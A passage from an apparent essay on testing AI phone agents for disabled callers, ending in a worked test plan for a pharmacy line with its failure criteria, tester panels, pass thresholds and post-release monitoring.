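Testing can reveal faults even when a group is too small to produce meaningful percentages. Testing four people can't show whether a system fails 50% or 70% of people like them, but if even one of them can't hang up, cancel or reach a human, the system has a fault that needs fixing. Teleki and colleagues recommend studying in depth a few people chosen for their differences, including people with combinations of conditions that nobody else in the sample shares. Companies could also share a paid panel of testers, as the technology companies behind the Speech Accessibility Project already share recordings.

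Three percent of a million users is 30,000 people, so a group that seems too small to matter commercially may not be. That figure doesn't include people who left before the company started counting.

The most serious objection to splitting results by disability is privacy, because it seems to require a list of disabled customers. A company can avoid this by testing paid volunteers who agree to disclose their disabilities for the test, without using customer records. It can also ask about function instead of diagnosis. For a phone line, asking "Do people on the phone often ask you to repeat yourself?" is more relevant than asking for the name of a disease.

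For ordinary customers, a company can report how the worst-served tenth of users are doing without knowing why they are badly served. That figure covers only people who still use the product, so it can't replace the panel. A published table with one deafblind tester from a small town identifies that person, so the company can combine small groups in public and still use the separate results to fix the product.

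### A test plan for a pharmacy phone line

A pharmacy chain, for example, might want an AI agent to answer its phones. Callers would reorder medicines they already take, ask when an order will be ready and change the collection date. The agent would speak English, and callers could also use the keypad or real-time text.

Before anyone tests the agent, the chain pays eight disabled customers and two pharmacists to agree on the failures that would stop its release. They choose three:

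- The agent orders a wrong medicine or dose and the caller gets no clear chance to correct it.
- A caller who asks for help with an urgent symptom doesn't reach a person.
- The agent ends a call, or traps the caller in a loop, without offering another way to finish.

The chain next runs the tests that don't need human participants. It plays existing recordings of atypical speech to the agent, checks how the agent handles the names of the chain's 200 most common medicines, and uses synthetic callers to find broken steps. If the agent fails badly, the developers fix it before asking people to test it.

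Then 150 people try it. The plan includes 20 people with dysarthria (severe in at least eight), 20 who stutter, 20 with aphasia, 20 with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, 20 who are deaf or hard of hearing, and 20 who use AAC. The other 30 are a comparison group with a range of local accents. Some testers in every group have never used a voice assistant or have given up on one. The chain finds them through its own counters, through disability organisations and online.

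Each person makes four calls on each of two days, from home on their own phone. They use made-up prescriptions so that staff can check what the agent ordered. In one call the agent deliberately misreads the medicine, to test whether the caller notices and can correct it. Callers learn from the consent form that some errors will be deliberate, but not which ones. A separate recorder captures the whole call, including anything the caller says after the agent has cut them off.

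For each call, staff note whether the order was right, how many attempts it took, whether the agent interrupted, how long the call lasted, whether the caller gave up and whether anyone helped. Afterwards they ask the caller how tiring the call was and what they would do next time. An answer such as "get my son to ring" counts as a problem even if the order was correct.

A group passes if at least 18 of the 20 people tested can order a medicine without help, using whichever method they prefer. If the group fails, the chain tests 20 more people from it, and at least 18 of them must succeed. An agent that works for 95% of every group would have about a 3% chance of failing this rule in at least one group. An agent that works for only 75% of a group would have a 17% chance of passing for that group, so the chain needs to keep checking after release.

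If any of the three critical failures occurs even once, the chain fixes the cause and repeats the calls. Even if none occurs with the 150 testers, a fault could still affect up to about 2% of callers. The agent should therefore order only medicines already on the caller's record, and a pharmacist should check each order before it goes out.

The staffed line stays open on the same number until every group has passed. After release, the chain samples calls that ended early and phones back callers who have agreed to be contacted. Because the call logs leave out people who never call, the chain also surveys customers twice a year at the counter, by post and by text. It asks how they order their medicines, whether they have tried the phone line and whether somebody else calls for them.

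Alsayegh and Masood warn that companies can change the models behind commercial speech services without guaranteeing a stable version. The chain therefore keeps its testers' recorded calls, with their permission, and replays them whenever its supplier updates the model. It also pays a smaller group of testers to call again, because a recording can't react when a new version interrupts it.
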